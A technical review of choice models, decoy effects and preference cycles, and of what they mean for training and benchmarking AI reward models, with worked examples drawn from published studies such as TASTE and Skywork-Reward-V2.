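The decoy costs the same as the target but is worse, so there is no reason to buy it. The competitor costs more than the decoy, so only the target is clearly better than the decoy. Huber and colleagues predicted that adding the decoy would make people more likely to choose the target.

The experiment covered six kinds of product. Each of the two main options was the target in turn, with two different decoys, making 24 cases. Adding the decoy raised the target's share in 18 of them, and the average change across all 24 was a gain of 9.2 percentage points. For one car, the share rose from 44% to 66%. The average effect was largest for television sets (16 points) and smallest for lotteries (2 points). Only about 2% of choices went to the decoy itself. Each share measured with a decoy is based on only 33 to 40 people, so the individual results are much less reliable than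 the average.

The effect was weaker when the same people chose twice. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. The target's share was 56% with the decoy and 53% without it. Huber and colleagues think many students repeated their earlier answers.

They suggest that a decoy with a quality of 40 may make the competitor's 20-point advantage look smaller by widening the range of qualities on offer. However, decoys that widened the range further had no greater effect, so this can't be the whole explanation. They also suggest that people may compare the options in pairs and choose the one with the most wins. This would favor the target, which always beats the decoy, while the competitor may not.

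Later researchers disputed how general the effect is. Critics reported that it appears when numbers describe every attribute, as they did here, but typically not when people taste a drink or judge a hotel room's quality from a photo. Wikipedia's *Decoy effect* lists other conditions, including that people can easily see one option dominates the decoy, and cites a newer study that found the effect when options were shown as scatter plots. Huber and colleagues expected dominance to matter less with more options or attributes, because people would be less likely to notice it. These experiments are weak evidence that decoys affect how people judge chatbot responses, which don't come with a short list of numerical attributes.

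### Which models decoys rule out

Where decoy effects do occur, no random utility model can represent them. This includes Luce's rule, mixtures of rankings, mixtures of Bradley–Terry models and the score distributions of Siththaranjan and colleagues. Adding more groups to a mixture doesn't help, because regularity holds for each group's choice probabilities and therefore for any average of them.

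Vector models, the hybrid model and pairwise models predict only choices between two options, so they can't represent decoy effects but aren't contradicted by them. Decoy effects also don't imply cycles, because people could prefer the competitor to the target, and both to the decoy, and still choose the target when they see all three.

Training can also create a decoy effect that isn't in anyone's preferences. In the earlier example of five people and three colours, blue is the Condorcet winner, but Bradley–Terry scores put red first. Everyone prefers red to green, but two of the five prefer green to blue, so green acts as a decoy for red. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* tested this by training language models with and without green in the data. The model trained by RLHF almost never chose red when the data had only red and blue, but chose it nearly every time when green was added.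 A language model trained towards the maximal lottery chose blue nearly every time in both cases.

### Letting each option affect the others

Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, propose a model in which every option can raise or lower the appeal of every other. They call it the context-dependent random utility model, although it can violate regularity and so is not a random utility model in the sense used above. Its formula is

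$$P(x \mid S) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_{z \in S,\, z \ne x} u_{xz}\right)}{\sum_{y \in S} \exp\left(\sum_{z \in S,\, z \ne y} u_{yz}\right)}$$

where $u_{xz}$ is the effect of $z$'s presence on the utility of $x$. Luce's rule is the special case in which $u_{xz} = -v_z$ for every $x$, with $v_z$ the logarithm of $z$'s weight. The utility of $x$ is then $v_x$ minus a total that is the same for every option in the set.

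For two options, the preference score of $x$ over $y$ is $u_{xy} - u_{yx}$, which can be any number. The model can therefore represent any preference matrix without zeros and ones, including those with cycles. When $z$ is added, the log-odds of $x$ against $y$ become

$$\log\frac{P(x \mid \{x,y,z\})}{P(y \mid \{x,y,z\})} = (u_{xy} - u_{yx}) + (u_{xz} - u_{yz})$$

so the second bracket is the context effect. Take the car whose share rose from 44% to 66%, and suppose that 32% chose the other car and 2% the decoy. The log-odds rise from −0.24 to 0.72, so the decoy's effect is 0.97 in the target's favour.

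The context-dependent model has $n(n-1) - 1$ free parameters for $n$ options. It has one $u$ for each ordered pair, but one fewer free parameter because adding the same amount to every $u$ changes no probabilities. A fully general model, with separate probabilities for every set, has $(n-2)2^{n-1} + 1$. For ten options, Luce's rule has 9 free parameters, the context-dependent model has 89 and the general model has 4,097.

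With three options, the context-dependent and general models both have five parameters, and the context-dependent model can match any choice probabilities strictly between zero and one. With four or more options, it can no longer match all of them, because it adds together the effects of different rivals. For example, a second copy of the decoy would shift the model's log-odds by another 0.97, although people would probably react less to the copy than to the original.

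Seshadri and colleagues also describe a version with fewer parameters, which sets $u_{xz} = t_x \cdot c_z$. Each option has a vector $t$ for its role as a candidate and a vector $c$ for its role as context for the others. When only two options are on offer, this is the blade-chest model.

They tested Luce's axiom on surveys of 5,029 commuting trips and 3,157 shopping trips around San Francisco, and rejected it with a p-value of $10^{-7}$. In simulations, their test wrongly rejected the axiom slightly less than 5% of the time, as intended, while a test based on the fully general model rejected it far too often. Their model also predicted held-out trips better than both Luce's rule and mixtures of it.

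But nobody assigned the travellers' options at random. People without a car may live closer to a bus stop, for example, so the bus could be more popular in sets without a car even if having a car as an option doesn't change anyone's judgement. The test shows that choices depart from Luce's axiom, but not necessarily that the set of options caused the departure.

### Why pairs can't reveal the effects of a larger set

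In a dataset of pairs, only the difference $u_{xy} - u_{yx}$ affects the predictions. Adding the same amount to both numbers changes nothing in the data but can completely change choices from three options. In each row below, people are indifferent between the options in every pair:

| Effects that aren't zero | A chosen from three | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| $u_{AC} = u_{CA} = \log 4$ | 44% | 11% | 44% |
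| $u_{AB} = u_{BA} = u_{AC} = u_{CA} = \log 4$ | 67% | 17% | 17% |

The last row violates regularity, because A gets 67% of choices from three options but only 50% in each pair. Pairwise data can't distinguish these three cases, no matter how much is collected. The same limit applies to every preference model, because models that agree about all pairs fit pairwise data equally well, even if they disagree about larger sets.

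Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from sets of any single size can't determine their model's parameters. Choices from all sets of each of two sizes are enough, as long as at least one of those sizes is neither two nor the full list. For ten responses, a developer could use all 45 pairs and all 120 triples. The fully general model would need data on all 1,013 sets of two or more responses.

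A fitted model still predicts choices from larger sets, but those predictions come from its assumptions. One common way to choose between equally good fits is to penalise large parameters. Seshadri and colleagues show that, with data on pairs only, a very small penalty makes $u_{xy}$ half the preference score of $x$ over $y$. Each option's utility in a larger set is then half the sum of its preference scores against the other options in that set. For the matrix with weights of 9, 3 and 1, this model predicts that 81% of people choose A from all three, while Luce's rule predicts 69%. Both models match every pair exactly, so we would have to ask people to choose from all three to find out which prediction is closer.

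### Effects of several options together

Zhang, Wang and colleagues extend this approach with a neural network that uses the options' features, so it can make predictions about new options. The network turns each option into a vector, averages the vectors into a summary of the set, and uses the summary to adjust each option's vector. One round of averaging and adjusting lets each option affect the others separately, a second lets pairs of options have a joint effect, and further rounds do the same for larger groups. The model may need joint effects to represent the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular when the set includes more extreme options on both sides of it.

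They compared models on bookings at one hotel and on the San Francisco surveys, without using features. The middle column is a model equivalent to that of Seshadri and colleagues. The table gives the loss on held-out choices:

| Dataset | Luce's rule | Separate effects | *DeepHalo* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 0.774 | 0.756 | 0.748 |
| Shopping trips | 1.726 | 1.569 | 1.526 |
| Commuting | 0.948 | 0.816 | 0.807 |

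Separate effects account for 70% to 93% of the improvement. On the shopping data, allowing joint effects of more than two options lowered the training loss only from 1.5339 to 1.5331.

They tested the model with features on 81,086 trips in London and 275,609 hotel searches on Expedia. Its held-out loss was lower than that of the best model without context effects, by 0.040 on the trips and 0.050 on the hotel searches, so it gave the options people chose about 4% and 5% more probability in relative terms. These gains are modest but much clearer than those from allowing cycles in the sushi and joke data. They could still partly reflect how the options came to be on offer, as with the San Francisco trips.

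### Letting the pair decide which features count

Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, model a different kind of context, in which the two options being compared determine what people pay attention to. Each option $i$ has known features $U_{ik}$, and each feature has a weight $w_k$ that the model learns. The preference score is

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{k \in \tau(i,j)} w_k\,(U_{ik} - U_{jk})$$

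where $\tau(i,j)$ is the set of features that stand out in that pair. Their rule selects the $t$ features on which the two options differ most. If $t$ includes every feature, this is a Bradley–Terry model whose scores are weighted sums of features.

Ignoring the other features can create cycles even if the full totals rank the options consistently. Suppose people compare these flats using only the feature with the largest difference, and each feature has a weight of 0.25:

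| Flat | Size | Location | Light | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 3 | 11 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 6 | 10 |

A and B differ most in size, where A is four points ahead, so A beats B with probability 73% (a preference score of 1). B and C differ most in location, so B beats C with probability 78% (a score of 1.25). C and A differ most in light, so C beats A with probability 73% (a score of 1). The three probabilities add up to 2.24, which is too high for any mixture of rankings.

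Bower and Balzano assume that people would use all the features if they could rank everything at once. If people also followed Luce's rule, 42% would choose A from the three flats, 33% B and 25% C. Only 27% choose B when A is the only alternative, so adding C would raise B's share to 33% and violate regularity.

The model is easy to fit because the features and the selection rule are fixed in advance. Only the weights are unknown, and the log-likelihood is concave in them. But a researcher has to supply suitable features, which is difficult for text.

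Bower and Balzano tested the model on judgements of how compact US legislative districts look. They trained it on 5,150 comparisons covering 94 pairs of districts, then compared its ranking of other districts with rankings by individual people. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Average agreement across the seven test sets was 0.35 for their model, 0.21 for Bradley–Terry with the same features and 0.28 for a neural network that gives each district a single score. Like Bradley–Terry, the neural network can't represent cycles, so about half of their model's gain over Bradley–Terry was possible without representing cycles.

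The comparisons showed little sign of cycles. Of 48 triples, 17 violated strong stochastic transitivity and three violated the moderate form, but none violated the weak form. In one triple, everyone judged A more compact than B and 67% judged B more compact than C, but only 70% judged A more compact than C.

There was some evidence that larger sets change judgements. Twenty pairs of districts appeared in both the pairwise comparisons and the longer rankings, and the majority preference reversed in four of them. With so few pairs, some of these reversals could be due to chance.

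When people judged which of two shoes looked more comfortable, sporty, open or pointed, the salient-feature model predicted their judgments no better than Bradley–Terry. Both were right about 68% of the time, averaged over the eight tests.

### Choice sets in reward modelling

When annotators rank several responses, developers can split each ranking into pairs to train a reward model. The model receives each pair without the other responses in the list, so any effect those responses had on how the annotator ordered the pair becomes noise in the labels.

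Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested language models for such effects. They asked two Llama 3 models to rank three responses to a prompt, then replaced one response and checked whether the order of the other two had reversed:

| Judge | Replaced response shown last | Replaced response shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

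When the replaced response came last, reversals were about as common (10.8%) as intransitive pairwise choices by the same judges (7.6%). Some reversals probably involved responses of nearly equal quality, where any change to the judge's input could reverse the order. Reversals were more common when the replaced response came first, which suggests that part of the effect depends on position. The test used only language models as judges, so it doesn't establish how often people reverse their preferences in this way.

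*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) uses choice sets for a different purpose. Its reward model lets the annotator reject all the responses, which an ordinary comparison doesn't allow. If $r_i$ is a response's reward relative to rejecting everything, then

$$P(\text{reject all}) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_i e^{r_i}}$$

A reward of zero therefore means that people would accept the response half the time if it were the only one offered. This gives the scores an absolute meaning that comparisons between responses can't provide.

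The formula follows Luce's axiom, so it has the same problem as in the bus example. Suppose a language model produces eight near-copies of a response, each with a reward of zero. The formula predicts that people accept one of them 89% of the time. But anyone who dislikes the first will probably dislike the rest, so the true figure should stay close to 50%. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* calls the axiom a tolerable approximation in its setting, but says that similar responses would need a richer model.

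## Human ratings of AI outputs: how often they form cycles and what a more expressive model gains

Vector and pairwise models can represent cycles, but this helps a developer only if people's preferences about AI outputs contain them. To find out, researchers need several people to compare at least three outputs for the same prompt. They also need to know how many cycles would appear by chance.

### How many cycles chance produces

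Suppose five people each rank four images, and we record the majority's choice for each of the six pairs. If everyone ranks the images at random, the majority choices contain a cycle 21.1% of the time. If the six choices were independent coin tosses, they would contain a cycle 62.5% of the time, because only 24 of the 64 possible outcomes fit a ranking. Random rankings produce fewer cycles because each person's own ranking contains none.

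The cycle rate expected by chance also depends on the number of images. With three images instead of four, five random rankings produce a cycle 6.9% of the time. A cycle rate of 15% is lower than chance for five people ranking four images, but more than twice the chance rate for five people ranking three.

### Designers judging AI images

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked ten professional designers to judge graphic designs from four image generators. Five judged how the designs looked, and the other five judged how well the designs matched a written description. The study used nine criteria, each with its own 80 prompts. For each prompt, each designer compared the four designs two at a time.

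| Criterion | Prompts with a majority cycle | Pairs on which two designers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Looks: overall | 15.0% | 58% |
| Looks: mood and tone | 12.5% | 57% |
| Looks: visual hierarchy | 8.7% | 56% |
| Looks: colour harmony | 13.8% | 55% |
| Looks: typography | 7.5% | 56% |
| Description: overall | 15.0% | 58% |
| Description: colour accuracy | 11.3% | 57% |
| Description: spatial accuracy | 15.0% | 59% |
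| Description: typography | 6.2% | 61% |

All nine cycle rates are below 21.1%, but only four are significantly below it on their own (visual hierarchy, colour accuracy and the two for typography). The evidence is much stronger when the nine are combined, with 84 cycles in 720 prompts (11.7%) compared with about 152 expected from random rankings.

Zhu and colleagues infer that the designers share a weak common order, with individual noise on top. A rough calculation supports this. If each pair that a ranking reverses from the shared order makes that ranking 0.52 times as likely, two people agree about as often as the designers did, and five people produce a cycle in 3.1% of sets of three. That is 45% of the rate for random rankings, compared with 55% for the designers. Uneven agreement could explain the difference without any real cycles, because designers probably agreed more on some prompts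 than on others, and prompts with little agreement produce most of the accidental cycles.

The low cycle rates don't rule out factions, meaning groups of designers with consistent but conflicting tastes. Three factions like Condorcet's would raise the cycle rate, but two factions with opposite rankings would lower it to zero, because the larger one would win every pair. Zhu and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude from the low rates that there are no factions and recommend a single reward model over a mixture on that basis.

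The cycles that appeared were weak. A consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three steps in a cycle, so five designers with consistent rankings can give the three steps at most ten votes. Each step needs at least three votes to win, so at least two steps must be 3–2 splits. One designer choosing differently on either of those pairs would have removed the cycle.

None of the designers' own choices formed a cycle, but this probably reflects how the researchers collected the data. The designers made 3,600 rankings, which contain 14,400 sets of three designs. Random mistakes on 1% of comparisons would have produced about 140 cycles. According to the paper, designers kept choosing "until their ranking was settled", which suggests the procedure left little room for inconsistent choices.

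### Sushi, films and photographic images

Zhu and colleagues applied the same measure to three older datasets by repeatedly drawing four items and five people:

| What people rated | Sets of four with a majority cycle | Pairs on which two people agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 10.7% | 57% |
| Films (MovieLens) | 14.6% | 61% |
| AI images, mostly photographic (HPSv2) | 6.0% | 65% |
| Random rankings | 21.1% | 50% |

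The films produced more cycles than the sushi, even though people agreed about the films more often. This may be because film viewers fall into groups with different tastes. However, MovieLens users rate films from one to five, so many films tie, and turning tied ratings into strict rankings could also create cycles.

### Significance tests and Chatbot Arena

Five people are too few to establish a cycle for any one prompt. Chatbot Arena has thousands of votes for many pairs of chatbots, but they are spread over many prompts. Researchers published several relevant tests in 2026, each starting from a different assumption.

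*A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* starts by assuming that preferences are not transitive, so rejecting this assumption is positive evidence of a consistent order. For each set of three options, the test measures how strongly the votes count against a cycle in either direction, then it uses the weakest result across the sets. The test needs a lot of data. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C with 60% of the votes each time, the result becomes significant at the 5% level only with about 105 votes per pair. The paper applies the test only to simulated data.

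Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, instead assume that score differences explain the preferences and look for a cyclic part. They report substantial intransitivity in real data, but a large cyclic part doesn't by itself establish a majority cycle.

Luo and Liu (2026), in *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection*, test for a ranking rather than for cycles. They keep the size of every winning margin but choose the winners by coin toss, then check whether ratings explain the real margins better than the random ones. A single set of three options can never give a significant result, because six of the eight possible outcomes have no cycle, so the p-value is at least 0.75. Eleven such sets that share one option and have no cycles together give a p-value of $0.75^{11}$, about 0.04.

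Luo and Liu applied their test to 22,998 Chatbot Arena votes, separated by language. For eight chatbots in the LLaMA family, ratings explained 79.8% of the squared margins. When winners were drawn at random, ratings explained 26.4% on average and never reached 79.8% in 199,999 draws. In the Pythia family, one of two chatbots won 109 of 164 votes. This result was significant under a Bradley–Terry test but not under Luo and Liu's, partly because the winner differed between languages. Two chatbots can't form a cycle, so failing Luo and Liu's test doesn't show that preferences are cyclic.

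*Inclusion Arena* (2025) compares Chatbot Arena with votes from people using real apps. It fits a two-coordinate vector model to each dataset, in which every chatbot's second coordinate is 1 if Bradley–Terry is exactly right. The second coordinates were close to 1 in the app data but more spread out in the Chatbot Arena data. The paper interprets this spread as a sign of potential cycles, but spread alone is weak evidence because cycles are impossible if every second coordinate is positive.

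In a larger study, *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes and found a departure from Bradley–Terry that doesn't require cycles. Votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predict, and votes between different models from the same company were 1.12 times as decisive. Their explanation is that near-copies differ in only a few details, so people compare them on those details. A correction with four to six parameters predicted new votes better, mostly by modelling ties, but barely changed the leaderboard order.

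None of these analyses establishes a cycle in the human votes on Chatbot Arena. They also compare whole chatbots, while a reward model has to compare individual responses.

### Most preference datasets can't show a cycle

A cycle among responses requires three responses to the same prompt, with each pair compared. Jahan and colleagues used about 33,000 public Chatbot Arena conversations, which have only two responses each.

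SHP-2, a dataset of comments from Reddit and Stack Exchange, has about 900,000 prompts and 4.8 million responses, or more than five per prompt. Its labels can't form a cycle, whatever the voters thought, because they follow the order of the comments' vote scores. If a later comment has a higher score than an earlier one, the dataset treats the later comment as preferred.

Jahan and colleagues combined these two datasets with a third to get 1.3 million comparisons on 300,000 questions. Nearly all the comparisons came from SHP-2, because the other two datasets contributed at most about 53,000 examples. The average of more than four comparisons per question may therefore not be enough to look for cycles.

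Rankings and ratings can show a cycle only if several people rated the same outputs. The image data used to train HPSv2 has one annotator per comparison. The test data has ten per prompt but covers only 400 prompts. ImageReward, another image dataset, includes rankings of four to nine images, but the public version doesn't identify the annotators, so researchers can't tell which choices came from the same person.

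### How much accuracy could cycles add?

Disagreement between people limits accuracy far more than cycles do. In the designers' data, 47% of pairs were 3–2 splits, 36% were 4–1 and only 17% were unanimous. Zhu and colleagues calculate that a randomly chosen designer agreed with the majority 74.1% of the time, and use this as a ceiling on the accuracy of models that imitate the panel.

That figure counts each designer's own vote as part of the majority, so five people voting by coin toss would average 68.75%. If we compare each designer with the majority of the other four, counting a 2–2 tie as half an agreement, agreement falls to about 60%.

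Zhu and colleagues also trained small preference models on these data. Their best model that scored each image separately predicted the majority's choice 58.3% of the time, and a model that considered both images together reached 61.1%. The second model therefore predicted the panel's choices about as well as another designer would. The best of nine existing models, trained on more than 640,000 comparisons of AI images, reached 54.3%.

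Could representing cycles explain the gain of 2.8 percentage points? Among four options, reversing a single pair is always enough to remove every cycle. A ranking can therefore match at least five of the six majority choices for each prompt. If a share $c$ of prompts has a cycle, the best ranking's accuracy is

$$1 - \frac{c}{6}$$

With cycles on 11.7% of prompts, this is 98.1%, so representing every cycle would add at most 1.9 percentage points, even if all the cycles were real. The joint model's gain therefore probably came at least partly from something else, such as processing both images together.

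Some of the gain may also be noise. The gain came mainly from pairs with 3–2 splits, where accuracy rose from 55.8% to 60.2%, while accuracy on unanimous pairs fell from 67.7% to 65.3%. Adding the criterion to the joint model's text input lowered its overall accuracy to 58.6%.

The possible gain is even smaller if the test counts individual votes instead of majority choices. A ranking that gets a 3–2 split wrong still matches two of the five votes, only one fewer than a correct prediction would. At the designers' cycle rate, the possible gain is usually about 0.4 percentage points overall.

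Extra flexibility can also make predictions worse. Lee and Chen used log-likelihood to measure how much probability each model gave to new results, with zero as a perfect score. Compared with Bradley–Terry, their model that allows cycles scored 11% closer to zero on *StarCraft II* but 3% further from it on tennis.

### What reward benchmarks can test

Most benchmarks for reward models can't reward representing cycles at all. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, use seven of them:

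| Benchmark | What determines the better response |
|---|---|
| RewardBench | A fixed choice between two responses |
| RewardBench 2 | The best of several responses |
| PPE Correctness | Correct answers in maths, coding, science and following instructions |
| JudgeBench | Correct answers in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding |
| RM-Bench | Small differences, such as a factual error |
| RMB | GPT-4's ratings, with human checks |
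| PPE Preference | People's votes on Chatbot Arena |

In the first six, we can describe the right verdicts with one number per response, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so a perfect reward model could get full marks. Having more responses per prompt doesn't change this. PPE Correctness has 32, but every correct answer still belongs above every incorrect one.

PPE Preference is different because its 16,000 labels come from people and include matters of taste. But each vote compares two responses in a separate conversation, so the votes never form a cycle. A reward model could match every vote by scoring the chosen response in each pair higher.

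### Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu, Zeng and colleagues kept the Bradley–Terry model and improved the data. They acknowledge that human preferences are often intransitive and treat Bradley–Terry as an approximation. They started with 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources and cleaned them in two stages.

The first stage covered up to a million comparisons over eight rounds. Human annotators checked some labels, using guidelines, search engines and AI tools. Language models labelled other comparisons after seeing similar examples that people had checked. Each round focused on comparisons like those the current reward model got wrong.

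The second stage was automatic. The researchers trained a "gold" reward model on the human-checked labels alone. They used it, the best reward model from the first stage and language-model judges to decide which of the remaining labels to keep. This left 26 million comparisons, on which they trained eight reward models. Here are the scores for the largest version, compared with an earlier Bradley–Terry model almost nine times its size:

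| Benchmark | INF-ORM, 70 billion parameters | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 95.1 | 96.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 76.5 | 84.1 |
| PPE Preference | 64.2 | 77.3 |
| PPE Correctness | 64.4 | 83.4 |
| RMB | 70.5 | 86.4 |
| RM-Bench | 75.4 | 92.8 |
| JudgeBench | 70.2 | 80.0 |
| Average | 73.8 | 85.8 |

An experimental version, which also used discarded comparisons with their labels reversed, averaged 88.6.

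Better data seems to explain most of the improvement. The team's earlier reward model, also built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 71.8 on RewardBench 2. The new one scored 12.3 points higher, although both can represent the same preferences. On the same benchmark and base model, the hybrid model beat Bradley–Terry by less than one point.

In an experiment with an earlier set of 16 million comparisons, adding 12 million uncleaned ones made almost no difference. After eight rounds of the first stage, the average benchmark score was 72.2 with the original labels, 79.0 with filtered labels and 83.0 when the researchers also reversed labels that the checks had rejected. When filtering was done without human guidance, the score was 74.2.

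They also relabelled their human-checked comparisons in four ways and measured how often the new labels matched the existing ones:

| Method | Objective comparisons | Subjective comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| Language models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, plus similar labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

Liu, Zeng and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that their method makes labels more consistent. But the comparison favours the full method. The original annotators had used AI tools and detailed guidelines, so people without AI tools were more likely to disagree with them. The full method also used examples from the same human-checked set, so it could have picked up how those annotators decide. On subjective comparisons, human guidance without those examples was only one point better than people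 working alone.

The 93% and 84% figures also apply to labels, not to the finished reward model. On a separate internal test, the eight-billion-parameter model matched people's judgments 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o.

### Does cleaning remove real disagreement?

Correcting conflicting labels carries the same risk as filtering out a judge's cycles, because some of the conflicts may reflect real preferences. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their guidelines may not capture minority preferences and that one reward model may not represent everyone.

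Several parts of their method make this more likely. They gave priority to objective, uncontroversial comparisons and discarded those where an annotator couldn't decide which response was better. The second stage also removes any cycles in the original preferences. One of its checks keeps a label only if it matches the gold reward model's ranking, and no reward model's ranking can match every step of a cycle.

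Other evidence suggests that most of the rejected labels were wrong. People who checked samples from the second stage agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of its reversals. If the filter had often broken up real majority cycles, people would have disagreed with more of the reversals. In a cycle where two-thirds of people support each step, for example, only a third would agree with the reversed step.

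Leaving conflicting labels in the data also causes problems. In early experiments, Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that mixing opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial cues such as formatting. Describing the preference behind each comparison helped avoid this, because labels that apply to different preferences don't conflict. The team left this approach for future work, but it could preserve disagreement between people without a model that represents cycles.

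Cleaning can still change whose preferences count, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues found when they filtered out inconsistent annotators. Higher benchmark scores can't rule this out, because the benchmarks don't contain cycles and most of their questions have one right answer. A cleaning method could therefore remove every real cycle from the training data without lowering the benchmark score.

### A test that could show a gain

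Researchers would need to find cycles in human preferences before they could show that representing them helps. They could start with prompts that have no right answer, such as requests for advice or short stories, and collect four or five good responses to each. People would then compare every pair of responses to the same prompt, answering the same question each time. By recording who made each choice, researchers could tell whether a cycle exists in one person's preferences or appears only when several people's consistent rankings are combined.

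A first round of comparisons would identify possible cycles, and new participants would then judge only those pairs. The new votes are needed because a search through thousands of sets will always find some that look cyclic by chance. To confirm a cycle of three, each step would need a majority significantly above one half. If two thirds of people favour each step, 100 votes per pair would confirm the cycle about 89% of the time at the 5% level. If only 60% do, a similar success rate would require about 300 votes per pair.

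Liu, Zeng and colleagues estimate that each of their labels cost $0.10 to $0.70. At those prices, the 900 votes needed to test one 60% cycle would cost $90 to $630, and many of the candidates tested would turn out not to be cycles.

Researchers could then train a Bradley–Terry model and a model that allows cycles on the same data, starting from the same language model and tuning both with equal care. They would test both on confirmed cycles from prompts neither model had seen. A model that reliably beat the 66.7% limit for reward models would have learned something about cycles that applies to new text. An average over all prompts would be much less informative, because if 3% of sets of three contain a real cycle, representing them perfectly would raise overall accuracy by at most one percentage point.

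The researchers would also need to test both models on sets of responses with a confirmed order. If the more expressive model had a similar advantage there, its ability to represent cycles would probably not explain the advantage.
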